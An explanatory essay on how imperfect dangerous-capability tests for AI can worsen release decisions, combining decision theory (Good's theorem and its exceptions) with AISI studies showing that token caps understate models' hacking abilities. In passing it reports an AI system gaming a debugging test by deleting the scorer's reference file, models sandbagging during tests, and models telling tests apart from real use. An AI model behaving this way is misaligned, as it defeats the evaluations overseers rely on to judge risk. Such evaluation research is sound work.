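# When an imperfect test for dangerous AI capabilities makes decisions worse

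## What a capability test tells a decision-maker

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and some governments run their own. The results influence whether a model is released, who may use it and what safeguards it has. But a poorly run test can miss a capability, and people may then trust the reassuring result more than they should. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, can be used to work out when such a test is better than no test and when it is worse.

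Most tests consist of tasks with a checkable outcome. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of hacking skill in which evaluators give the model code with a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it uses the flaw to find and submit a hidden piece of information. Larger tests chain many steps together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. Those two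 OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three GPT models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, which may be much more than a member of the public could get them to do.

### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

Developers test their own models, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company safety rules by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some developers also give outsiders access to their models. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and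 Standards for Super Intelligence, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* was published.

OpenAI's rules show how a test result leads to a decision. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes to harm, needs safeguards even during development. Internal safety leaders review the evidence and make a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting these rules,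 after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Legal requirements are also emerging, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies and governments "partially rely" on capability tests when making highly consequential release decisions. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

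Gekker and colleagues note that a test which misses a dangerous capability can lead to risky decisions, while one that is too strict can hold back a useful model unnecessarily and undermine its own credibility when a real risk appears. They therefore want evaluators to start with the decision, then ask, in order, who might do harm and how, which capability would make the critical difference, and at what level that capability becomes dangerous. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers sabotage their own employer, such as a power company. One threshold they suggest is that the system can write code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Setting such a threshold gives the question "is this model dangerous?" a yes-or-no answer, though that answer may still be unknown.

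### Success, failure and elicitation

Evaluators can't read a model's abilities off its internals, so they try to bring out the best it can do by using tools, prompts, extra training, repeated attempts and computing power. This is called elicitation. A test is under-elicited when evaluators put less effort into this than real users or attackers could, which means the test can miss a capability the model has.

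A model passes the test, as a car passes an inspection, if it does not solve the tasks and the test therefore does not reveal the dangerous capability. (AI researchers often use "pass" in the opposite sense, for a model that solves a task.) A model that has the capability can still pass, and that result is called a false negative. The test's sensitivity, written $s$, is the probability that it reveals the capability in a model that has it, so a dangerous model passes with probability $1-s$.

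Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success at a task is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. If a model breaks into a test network, the result sets a lower bound on its abilities that later findings cannot overturn. If it does not break in, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Better tools, more training or a new way of prompting the model might have changed the result (new tools alone have raised some scores many times over), and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Tests therefore cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do.

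AISI's report on Mythos Preview contains both kinds of result. AISI concluded from the model's success on The Last Ones that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The model failed on Cooling Tower, another simulated network, which centres on operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the network's ordinary IT sections. AISI also capped the model's attempts at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the cap.

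The lower bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model's success on The Last Ones doesn't show how it would fare against a well-defended target. Occasionally a success shows hardly anything. Gekker and colleagues describe models that answer from memory because the task was in their training data, and one AI system that got a nearly perfect score on a debugging task by deleting the file that the scorer compared its answer with. A success can fairly be called "conclusive" if the evaluators have checked how the model did it.

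And a failure is still worth something. How much depends on $s$. Call the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone takes the test result into account the prior, and the probability afterwards the posterior. If harmless models always pass, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{pass})}=(1-s)\times\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

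A pass multiplies the odds of danger by $1-s$, where $s$ is the test's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, which is strong evidence by most standards. With a sensitivity of 0.3, they fall by only 30%. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model's failure to show a capability is not strong evidence on its own, which in effect means that $s$ is low or unknown.

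They do allow for an exception in principle, when the worry is that people will misuse the model. Evaluators then need only be better than those people at getting dangerous work out of it. Evaluators may be able to use a version of the model without safety training, or train it specifically for the dangerous task, and an amateur attacker can do neither. This advantage shrinks against a well-funded state, and it mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The advantage also helps much less if the worry is about the model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no evaluator found. It might also underperform on purpose during the test, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more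 often.

### Sensitivity in a formal model

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model mathematically the idea that test results give a lower bound on danger. They put danger on a single scale, $y$, and order the tests by the level of danger that each can detect. The model under test has a true level $y_t$, which nobody observes. Tests for levels above $y_t$ never detect anything. Tests for levels at or below it may detect the danger, and the test sensitivity rate, $r(y)$, describes how readily they do so at each level. The estimate of danger, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level that any test detected, so it can be lower than $y_t$ but not higher.

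Now suppose that a model counts as dangerous above some threshold $y^*$, and that this model has crossed it. For the evaluators to miss the crossing, every test between $y^*$ and $y_t$ has to miss. Cut that stretch into thin slices of width $du$. The chance of a miss in one slice is about $1-r(u)\,du$, and multiplying the chances for all the slices together gives, in the limit,

$$P(\text{miss})=\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

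The sensitivity $s$ is one minus this, so it depends on how far the model is over the threshold and is not a fixed property of the test. A model barely over the threshold will usually pass because the tests have very little room to catch it. One far over the threshold will usually get caught, unless tests are sparse at the top of the scale.

The thinning out matters a lot. In one example, Bova and colleagues let danger run from 0 to 10, put the threshold at 5 and assume a modest, constant detection rate. The chance that the tests miss a model at the top of the scale is then a little less than 0.1. If the detection rate instead drops to a low value above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published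 test results. This is a problem for anyone who has to act on a pass, because they need to know $s$.

### A model to release

In this simplified example, an institution has to decide how to release one AI model, which is either dangerous or harmless rather than somewhere on a scale of danger. The probability that it is dangerous is 0.2, so out of a hundred models that look just like this one before testing, twenty have the dangerous capability.

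The institution can release the model with or without strong safeguards. Strong safeguards are costly protections, such as strict misuse filters and security, that prevent the harm. The losses, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | Model is dangerous (probability 0.2) | Model is harmless (probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Release with strong safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Release without them | 10 | 0 |

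Safeguards impose a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous. Without them, the expected loss is $10p$, where $p$ is the probability the institution assigns to danger when it decides. Safeguards are therefore worth having when $10p > 1$, or $p > 0.1$, even if the institution thinks the model is probably safe.

Before deciding, the institution can run a free test of sensitivity $s$. The test never raises a false alarm, so any model that fails it is dangerous. Bova and colleagues make the same simplification to keep their mathematics tractable. Real tests do sometimes flag a capability that isn't there, as the memorised answers and the deleted file suggest. In the example, a false alarm would lead to a loss of 1 from unneeded safeguards, whereas releasing a dangerous model without safeguards leads to a loss of 10, so the simplification leaves out the less serious error.

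What is the test worth? Decision analysts speak of the value of information, which is roughly what a decision-maker should be willing to pay for a piece of information before learning what it is. With losses in place of money, the value of a test is

$$\text{value}=\text{expected loss without the test}-\text{expected loss with the test}$$

A test has positive value if it improves decisions on average and negative value if it makes them worse. A well-known theorem shows that a free test never has negative value for an ideal reasoner. Institutions are not ideal reasoners, so a free test could have negative value for them, but the formula is still too incomplete to determine whether it does.

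The expected loss without the test depends on the default decision, meaning what the institution would have done otherwise. It might have put strong safeguards on the model or released it without them, and the expected losses of these two choices in the table are very different. The institution chooses by its own beliefs about the model and the test's sensitivity $s$. If it overestimates $s$, a pass will move its belief further from the prior than the evidence warrants. The test may look useful by the institution's probabilities but not by the true ones, which determine how much harm actually follows. We therefore need to ask compared with which default decision, and by whose probabilities, a test can have negative value.

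## Why free information cannot hurt an ideal Bayesian

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian can always expect to do at least as well by seeing the result of a free test before choosing how to act. An ideal Bayesian gives every possibility a probability, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in, and then picks the act with the lowest expected loss. Good's theorem concerns the average over every result the test might give, so individual results can still mislead. A dangerous model sometimes passes a good test, and an institution that then releases it without safeguards would have done better not to test it.

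This had puzzled philosophers for decades, though it may seem too obvious to need a proof. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes how the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson posed the problem in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack, and the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the probability becomes 1/5. Both probabilities are correct relative to the information behind them, and the problem is to explain why anyone would rather base a bet on the second. A. J. Ayer raised the same difficulty in 1957 with a horse race, and Good answered him in a three-page note showing that using more evidence improves the expected outcome of your choices. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of this in an unpublished note, Hosiasson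 had published a related argument, and L. J. Savage had included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

### The proof

Let $h$ stand for the possible states of the world (in the worked example, "dangerous" and "harmless"), $e$ for the possible test results, and $L(a,h)$ for the loss from act $a$ in state $h$. Without the test, the reasoner has to pick one act and live with it, so the expected loss is

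$$\min_a \sum_h P(h)\,L(a,h)$$

With the test, the reasoner picks an act after seeing the result, and the expected loss is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\min_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,L(a,h)$$

Good worked with gains, but the argument is the same for losses. It has four steps.

1. Find the best single act to choose in advance, and call it $a^*$.
2. Split the expected loss of $a^*$ by test result. Because $P(h)=\sum_e P(e)P(h\mid e)$, that loss equals $\sum_e P(e)\sum_h P(h\mid e)L(a^*,h)$.
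3. Take any one result $e$. The reasoner can still choose $a^*$ after seeing it, so the best act given $e$ has an expected loss no higher than that of $a^*$.
4. Since this holds for every result, it also holds for the weighted sum over results. The expected loss with the test is therefore no higher than the expected loss without it.

The third step is the key one. A reasoner who has seen a test result can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so they depart from $a^*$ only when they expect to gain by it. The test has positive value unless a single act is best after every possible result, in which case its value is zero, however much it changes the reasoner's beliefs.

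Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total after-tax income. It can apply one tax regime to the whole country, or give each state the regime that works best there. Choosing state by state can't lower the total, because the government can keep the national regime in any state where no other regime does better. The states correspond to the possible test results.

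Good also applied the theorem to evidence that someone already has. He argued that existing evidence can be thought of as a record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. An ideal institution with an old test report on file should therefore read it before deciding, if reading it takes negligible effort.

### A strong test and a weak one

In the worked example, the prior of 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.1, so an ideal institution with no test uses strong safeguards and has an expected loss of 1 per model, or 100 over a hundred such models.

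Now this institution gets a free test with a sensitivity of 0.9. Of the 20 dangerous models, 18 fail the test and get safeguards. The other 2 pass, as do all 80 harmless models. A model that passes has a probability of 2/82, or 0.024, of being dangerous. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the institution drops the safeguards for models that pass. The total loss is now 18 for safeguards plus 20 for harm from the 2 dangerous models that pass, which comes to 38, or 0.38 per model. The test lowers the loss per model from 1 to 0.38, so it is worth $1-0.38=0.62$ per model.

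All of this gain comes from the institution using safeguards on fewer models. Two dangerous models do harm that would not have happened without the test, because every model would then have had safeguards. The test is still worth having by these numbers, because removing safeguards from 82 models reduces losses by 82 and the resulting harm adds 20.

With a sensitivity of 0.3, only 6 dangerous models fail and 14 pass. The probability of danger after a pass is 14/94, or 0.149. This is lower than the prior of 0.2, but not low enough to justify release without safeguards. Safeguards on the 94 models that passed would give a total loss of 94, while releasing them without safeguards would give an expected loss of 140. An ideal institution therefore keeps the safeguards whatever the result. Its expected loss stays at 1, so the test is worth exactly 0.

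The test's value is never negative. It is zero when the sensitivity $s$ is below 5/9, or about 0.56, because a pass still leaves the probability of danger above 0.1. Above 5/9, the value is $1.8s-1$, which rises to 0.8 for a perfect test.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves the theorem with a graph, which here plots the lowest expected loss the institution can achieve against the probability of danger, $p$. The curve climbs from 0 to 1 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.1, then stays flat because the institution uses safeguards. A curve that bends only downwards like this is concave (Skyrms plots gains, so his is convex). A test may raise or lower the probability of danger, but the possible posteriors average out to the prior. The expected loss with the test is therefore the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the curve at the two posteriors. Such a line never rises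 above a concave curve, so the test can't increase the expected loss. For the strong test, the line runs from $p=0.024$ to $p=1$ and has a height of 0.38 at the prior. For the weak test, it starts at $p=0.149$, where the curve is already flat, so it lies along the curve and the test doesn't reduce the expected loss. The general result is Jensen's inequality, which Skyrms uses to extend the theorem to people who can't put what they learned into words, as long as they regard the change in their beliefs as genuine learning before it happens.

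The same approach can also compare tests with each other. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for every ideal reasoner, whatever their prior and the stakes. Suppose we spoil the strong test by rolling a die whenever it reveals the capability, reporting the capability on a one or a two and a pass otherwise. The spoiled test has a sensitivity of $0.9\times\tfrac13=0.3$, and harmless models still always pass, so it is the same as the weak test. Blackwell proved that every ideal reasoner does at least as well with the original test as with a spoiled copy, and that only tests related in this way have such a universal ranking. Having no test is like having a copy so spoiled that it carries no information, so it ranks lowest, as Good's theorem requires. Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9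 but also flags a tenth of harmless models, some reasoners should prefer it to the weak test and others should not.

### The premises

Good's proof needs the following to be true, besides the assumption that people should minimise expected loss in the first place.

- The reasoner updates correctly, by Bayes' rule.
- The reasoner is certain in advance that they will update correctly, and that they will then choose the best act.
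- The reasoner has a single precise probability for each possibility.
- The reasoner can identify exactly which evidence they have received.
- Looking costs nothing.
- Looking changes the reasoner's beliefs and leaves the rest of the world alone.

An ideal reasoner updates correctly by definition, so only real reasoners can violate the first premise. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people update incorrectly, and people who over-update can end up worse off for having looked at the information. The last two premises can fail for anybody, but then the information isn't free in Good's sense and his theorem doesn't apply. Philosophers have argued that when one of the other three fails, even someone who makes no mistakes might rationally turn down free information.

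Some costs are easy to overlook. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine that you are choosing between a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express* when someone offers to tell you who did it. You have good reason to refuse, because reading the book would then be a worse option than it was before. As for looking that changes the world, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked one last time whether he is sure it's dry, he says yes, he lit it a little while ago to check. (A capability test could similarly change how developers and their competitors behave, which makes it part of a game.)

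Choosing to look can also be evidence of a bad outcome that looking does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor of people's choices has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Suppose she offers you a peek inside the opaque box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes, should refuse. They know that after peeking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, so peeking is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist can reply that peeking doesn't change what is already in the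 box. Good worked within Savage's theory, in which the reasoner's choice has no bearing on the state of the world.

### When the probabilities are imprecise

It may be unreasonable to claim that the probability of danger is exactly 0.2. Many philosophers think a rational person can have imprecise beliefs, which they represent by a set of probability functions. Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not always hold for such beliefs.

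Their example has two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. You know that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you know nothing about how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw a marble from. You can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. If you don't know which urn the coin picked, your probability for black is exactly one half, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal shortage in the other. The bet has an expected gain of 1, so you should take it.

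Suppose you find out that the coin picked urn X. X might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so your probability for black spreads to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which statisticians call dilation. The same happens if you hear that it was urn Y. The expected gain from the bet is now anywhere between −1 and 3. If you follow the cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expectation, you will decline the bet and get 0. You can foresee this from the start, so you would pay up to 1 not to find out which urn it is.

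Bradley and Steele also retell the story with a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in Y. Each of them, deciding alone, would want to know which urn it is. But they have to decide together, and the committee judges each option by the lower of their two estimates. Once they know which urn it is, one of them will always expect the bet to lose, so the committee won't bet. Both members can foresee this, so both would rather the committee didn't find out.

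Bradley and Steele blame the cautious rule. They prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if every probability function in the set ranks some other option above it. Under this rule you may still pay to avoid the evidence, but looking at it is always permitted too. Their proof applies Good's theorem to each probability function in the set separately. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, you may choose the act that a given function ranks highest, so no function makes it certain that looking will turn out worse than not looking. They also argue that every plausible rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes permits you to pay to avoid evidence.

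This weakens Good's theorem but does little harm in the worked example. Suppose the institution is sure of its prior of 0.2 but knows only that the test's sensitivity is between 0.3 and 0.9. After a pass, the probability of danger is between 0.024 and 0.149. A cautious institution will act on the upper end of that range and keep the safeguards, so its loss will be 1, the same as without the test. It may miss the benefit of a good test, but it is no worse off. The urns are different because either answer widens the range in both directions, whereas a pass in the worked example can only lower the probability of danger.

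### When the evidence is inexact

Ahmed and Salow keep the probabilities precise but dispute the idea that you can always tell what your evidence is. They ask you to imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, numbered from 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one position. If it points to 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

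Someone offers you two bets on the hand's position, one on odd and one on even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you give each an even chance, so you buy neither. Now suppose you look and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so the bet on even appears to have a two-in-three chance. You buy it and lose, because 53 is odd. If the hand had been at 52, you would have bought the bet on odd and lost that. You can work this out before looking, so you know that looking will cost you 60 cents.

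Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't use the same reasoning after you look, because you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that it was "51, 52 or 53", you could infer that the hand was at 52, since only that position gives you this evidence. But for all you can tell, the hand is at 53 and your evidence is "52, 53 or 54". Good assumed that the possible results of an observation never overlap, but these do.

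One might also object that evidence can't guide your choice if you don't know that you have it. Ahmed and Salow reply with an ancient story about a dog that follows a scent to a fork with three paths, sniffs at two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief about where the quarry went without knowing that it has a belief. A third objection is that a glance would surely make you favour the middle position. If you gave the true position a probability of 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, looking would help. Ahmed and Salow concede this, but with suitably priced bets, looking does harm whenever each neighbour gets a probability of more than a quarter.

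Epistemologists still disagree about whether perception ever works this way, and some describe the clock so that Good's theorem still holds. Ahmed and Salow claim only that the theorem depends on a debatable view of perception, which seems right. The clock has little bearing on capability tests that end in a written verdict, since "the test revealed the capability" and "it didn't" can't both be true and the reader can see which one was written. Readers may well be unsure how hard the evaluators tried, but Bayes' rule can handle that as ordinary uncertainty about $s$.

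Their other counterexample concerns the assumption about minimising expected loss. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11 than $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. But if both gambles also pay $1 million when the number is 12 or above, many people switch, because the second gamble now guarantees a million and the first still pays nothing if the number is 1. Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two gambles pay the same. If it isn't, the extra million is out of reach, so the original and altered choices are identical and the person can't keep both preferences. In at least one version of the choice, finding out can therefore lead them to pick a gamble they now reject, with no compensating benefit. Expected utility theorists reply that these preferences are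 irrational. Ahmed and Salow take no side, but they deny that this is obvious.

They still think a weaker principle holds, that if you can freely make your act depend on the answer to a question, you should. You needn't learn the answer yourself. For example, you could program a computer to place your bet according to what a coin is made of. The possible plans include doing the same thing whatever the answer, so being able to choose among them can't leave you worse off by your own judgment. In the worked example, the institution's best plan with the weak test is to use strong safeguards whether the model passes or fails.

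### Is avoiding evidence ever rational?

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld use the theorem to judge theories of rational choice. In a passage from *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) quoted in Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, they ask whether a theory should ever let people pay to avoid seeing free data. If it should not, the only acceptable theory they know of is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that obeys the usual rules of probability, including the rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many possibilities.

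That last condition excludes some strange priors. Suppose two whole numbers are picked at random, with every whole number equally likely. Before looking, you think the second is as likely as not to be the larger. Then you see that the first is seven million. Only finitely many whole numbers are smaller than that and infinitely many are larger, so you become certain that the second is larger. The same would have happened whatever the first number was. You would now pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the second number is larger, though you valued it at 50 cents a moment ago. You could predict this change before looking, so you would rather not look. This problem requires infinitely many possibilities, so it can't arise for an institution choosing between "dangerous" and "harmless".

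Neth argues that even under the one remaining theory, it is sometimes rational to decline free information. Good assumed that reasoners are certain they will update correctly. But that certainty rests on a prediction about their own minds, and even someone who always updates correctly can have good reason to doubt that they will. They might have a stroke, for example, or they might have read the psychological research on how badly people handle probabilities.

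His main character, Ann, knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning a dollar if she is right and losing two if she is wrong, or she can decline and get nothing. By her current probabilities, the bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so if she decides now, she declines. Seeing the first toss shouldn't change her mind, since the tosses are independent. But Ann thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy, in which case one head would make her 90% confident that the next toss will be tails, and she would take the bet. If she doesn't fall for it, she still declines and gets nothing, so looking at the first toss is worth $-\varepsilon/2$ dollars to her.

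In a second version, the information is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one head the chance of another is 2/3. If Ann reads this correctly, she takes a modest bet with an expected value of a third of a dollar. If she is overconfident, she takes a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10, with an expected value of −$2. (At 90% confidence, the figure Neth uses, the modest and reckless bets are in fact tied, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.) The value of looking is

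$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1/7.

Neth then proves two general results, assuming that your mistakes aren't correlated with the truth. First, doubt about your own updating never makes information more valuable. Second, even the slightest doubt makes information harmful in some possible decision. That decision may be contrived, though, and in the biased-coin case Ann can tolerate quite a lot of doubt before she should decline the information.

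Neth argues that Ann makes no mistake, in reply to the objection that she is irrational and the theorem was never meant for her. Ann intends to update correctly, and we can suppose that she always does. She just isn't certain that she will, and rationality can't require her to be certain of a prediction about her own psychology when the evidence is against it. This argument about Ann seems convincing to me, though Good's mathematics still holds.

 

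The two versions of Ann's problem match the two tests in the worked example. The weak test is like the fair coin. An institution that reads it correctly never changes its decision, so the test can't help, and any chance that the institution will drop its safeguards after a pass gives the test a negative value. Misreading the strong test does less harm, because dropping the safeguards after a pass is the right response. Trusting the pass too much therefore changes nothing, and trusting it too little only loses some of the test's value of 0.62.

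Of the philosophical exceptions, this one matters most for institutions, because they often have a record of their own misreadings and can plan around them. Neth's examples include blind grading, in which graders do without students' names, even though that information is free, because they might give it too much weight. He compares Ann to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to his judgement. An institution that expects to overrate a pass could likewise commit itself to a response before the test, or decline to run it.

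An institution is also more than one person. Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument doesn't work when you are deciding whether somebody else should get the information, because the third step of the proof uses the same probabilities to choose the act and to judge it. If a safety team that only advises, as at OpenAI, expects the leadership to read too much into a pass, it can reasonably prefer that the leadership not see the result, even though the team would want to see it.

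## How far tests understate what models can do

A test's sensitivity depends on how well the evaluators elicit the model's abilities, and researchers can see part of this effect by rerunning the same tasks with more effort. The computing budget is the easiest kind of effort to vary. An AI agent works on a hacking task by writing out its reasoning, running commands, reading the output and trying again, all of which uses tokens. Evaluators usually cap the tokens to keep tests cheap and comparable, and a task counts as unsolved if the agent reaches the cap before solving it.

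For a long time the caps made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer attempts mostly added cost without improving results. That seemed to change with the models released around November 2025. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

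### AISI's budget experiments

AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a private set of narrow hacking tasks, and condensed earlier work so that a long attempt fitted into what a model can read at once. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Irregular saw a similar rise on its own tasks when it let models take up to 1,000 turns. AISI cautions that the samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

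A later report, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the difference as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. One somewhat weaker model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

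The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests with 2.5 million tokens, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of eight months on the small budget would be five months on the large one. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, so a test with a fixed budget will tend to understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last.

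Ordinary attackers can afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. By the definition used here, a hacking test capped at 2.5 million tokens is therefore under-elicited if the attackers of concern have a few dozen dollars and access to the model.

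Evaluators have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A large developer or a government can afford that, but the cost rises quickly with harder tasks and larger token budgets. Extra tokens also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that after a certain point each tenfold increase helped less than the one before.

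### Where extra computing helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), another AISI study, looked beyond hacking. It gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. It learned whether each answer was right in only half of the attempts.

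| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
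| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, probably because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks over a lower range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. So the size of an elicitation gap depends on the evaluators' starting token budget as well as on the model.

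On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved when the budget rose about 600-fold. But when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best one, performance rose by 14 points. Someone using the model for medical advice may not get that gain, because they would have to know which answer was best. When only the first or last answer counted, results fell on most of the benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

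AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack got in, and a programmer can run the code. Real attackers get the same feedback, so a hacking test with a small computing budget can understate what they could do with a larger one. Because the benefit depends on how well an agent can check its work, the factor AISI found for hacking can't be assumed to apply to biology scores.

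The methods in these studies were deliberately simple. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose set-up for all the models, without tailoring it to each benchmark, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models examined were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap.

### Why a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first

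A token cap lowers scores more on hard tasks, which need more tokens, so it does more damage than if it lowered every score by the same proportion. AISI took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on a week's work. Since even these attempts follow this pattern, AISI thinks the tokens mostly reflect the amount of work in the task, and that waste can't explain them.

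Suppose the evaluators allow 2.5 million tokens. That is enough for a full attempt at a ten-minute task. But if a task takes at least 10 million tokens, even a model able to do it can't finish, and it scores zero, just like a model that didn't know how to begin. Each increase in the limit makes somewhat longer tasks possible, so the success rate rises gradually. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

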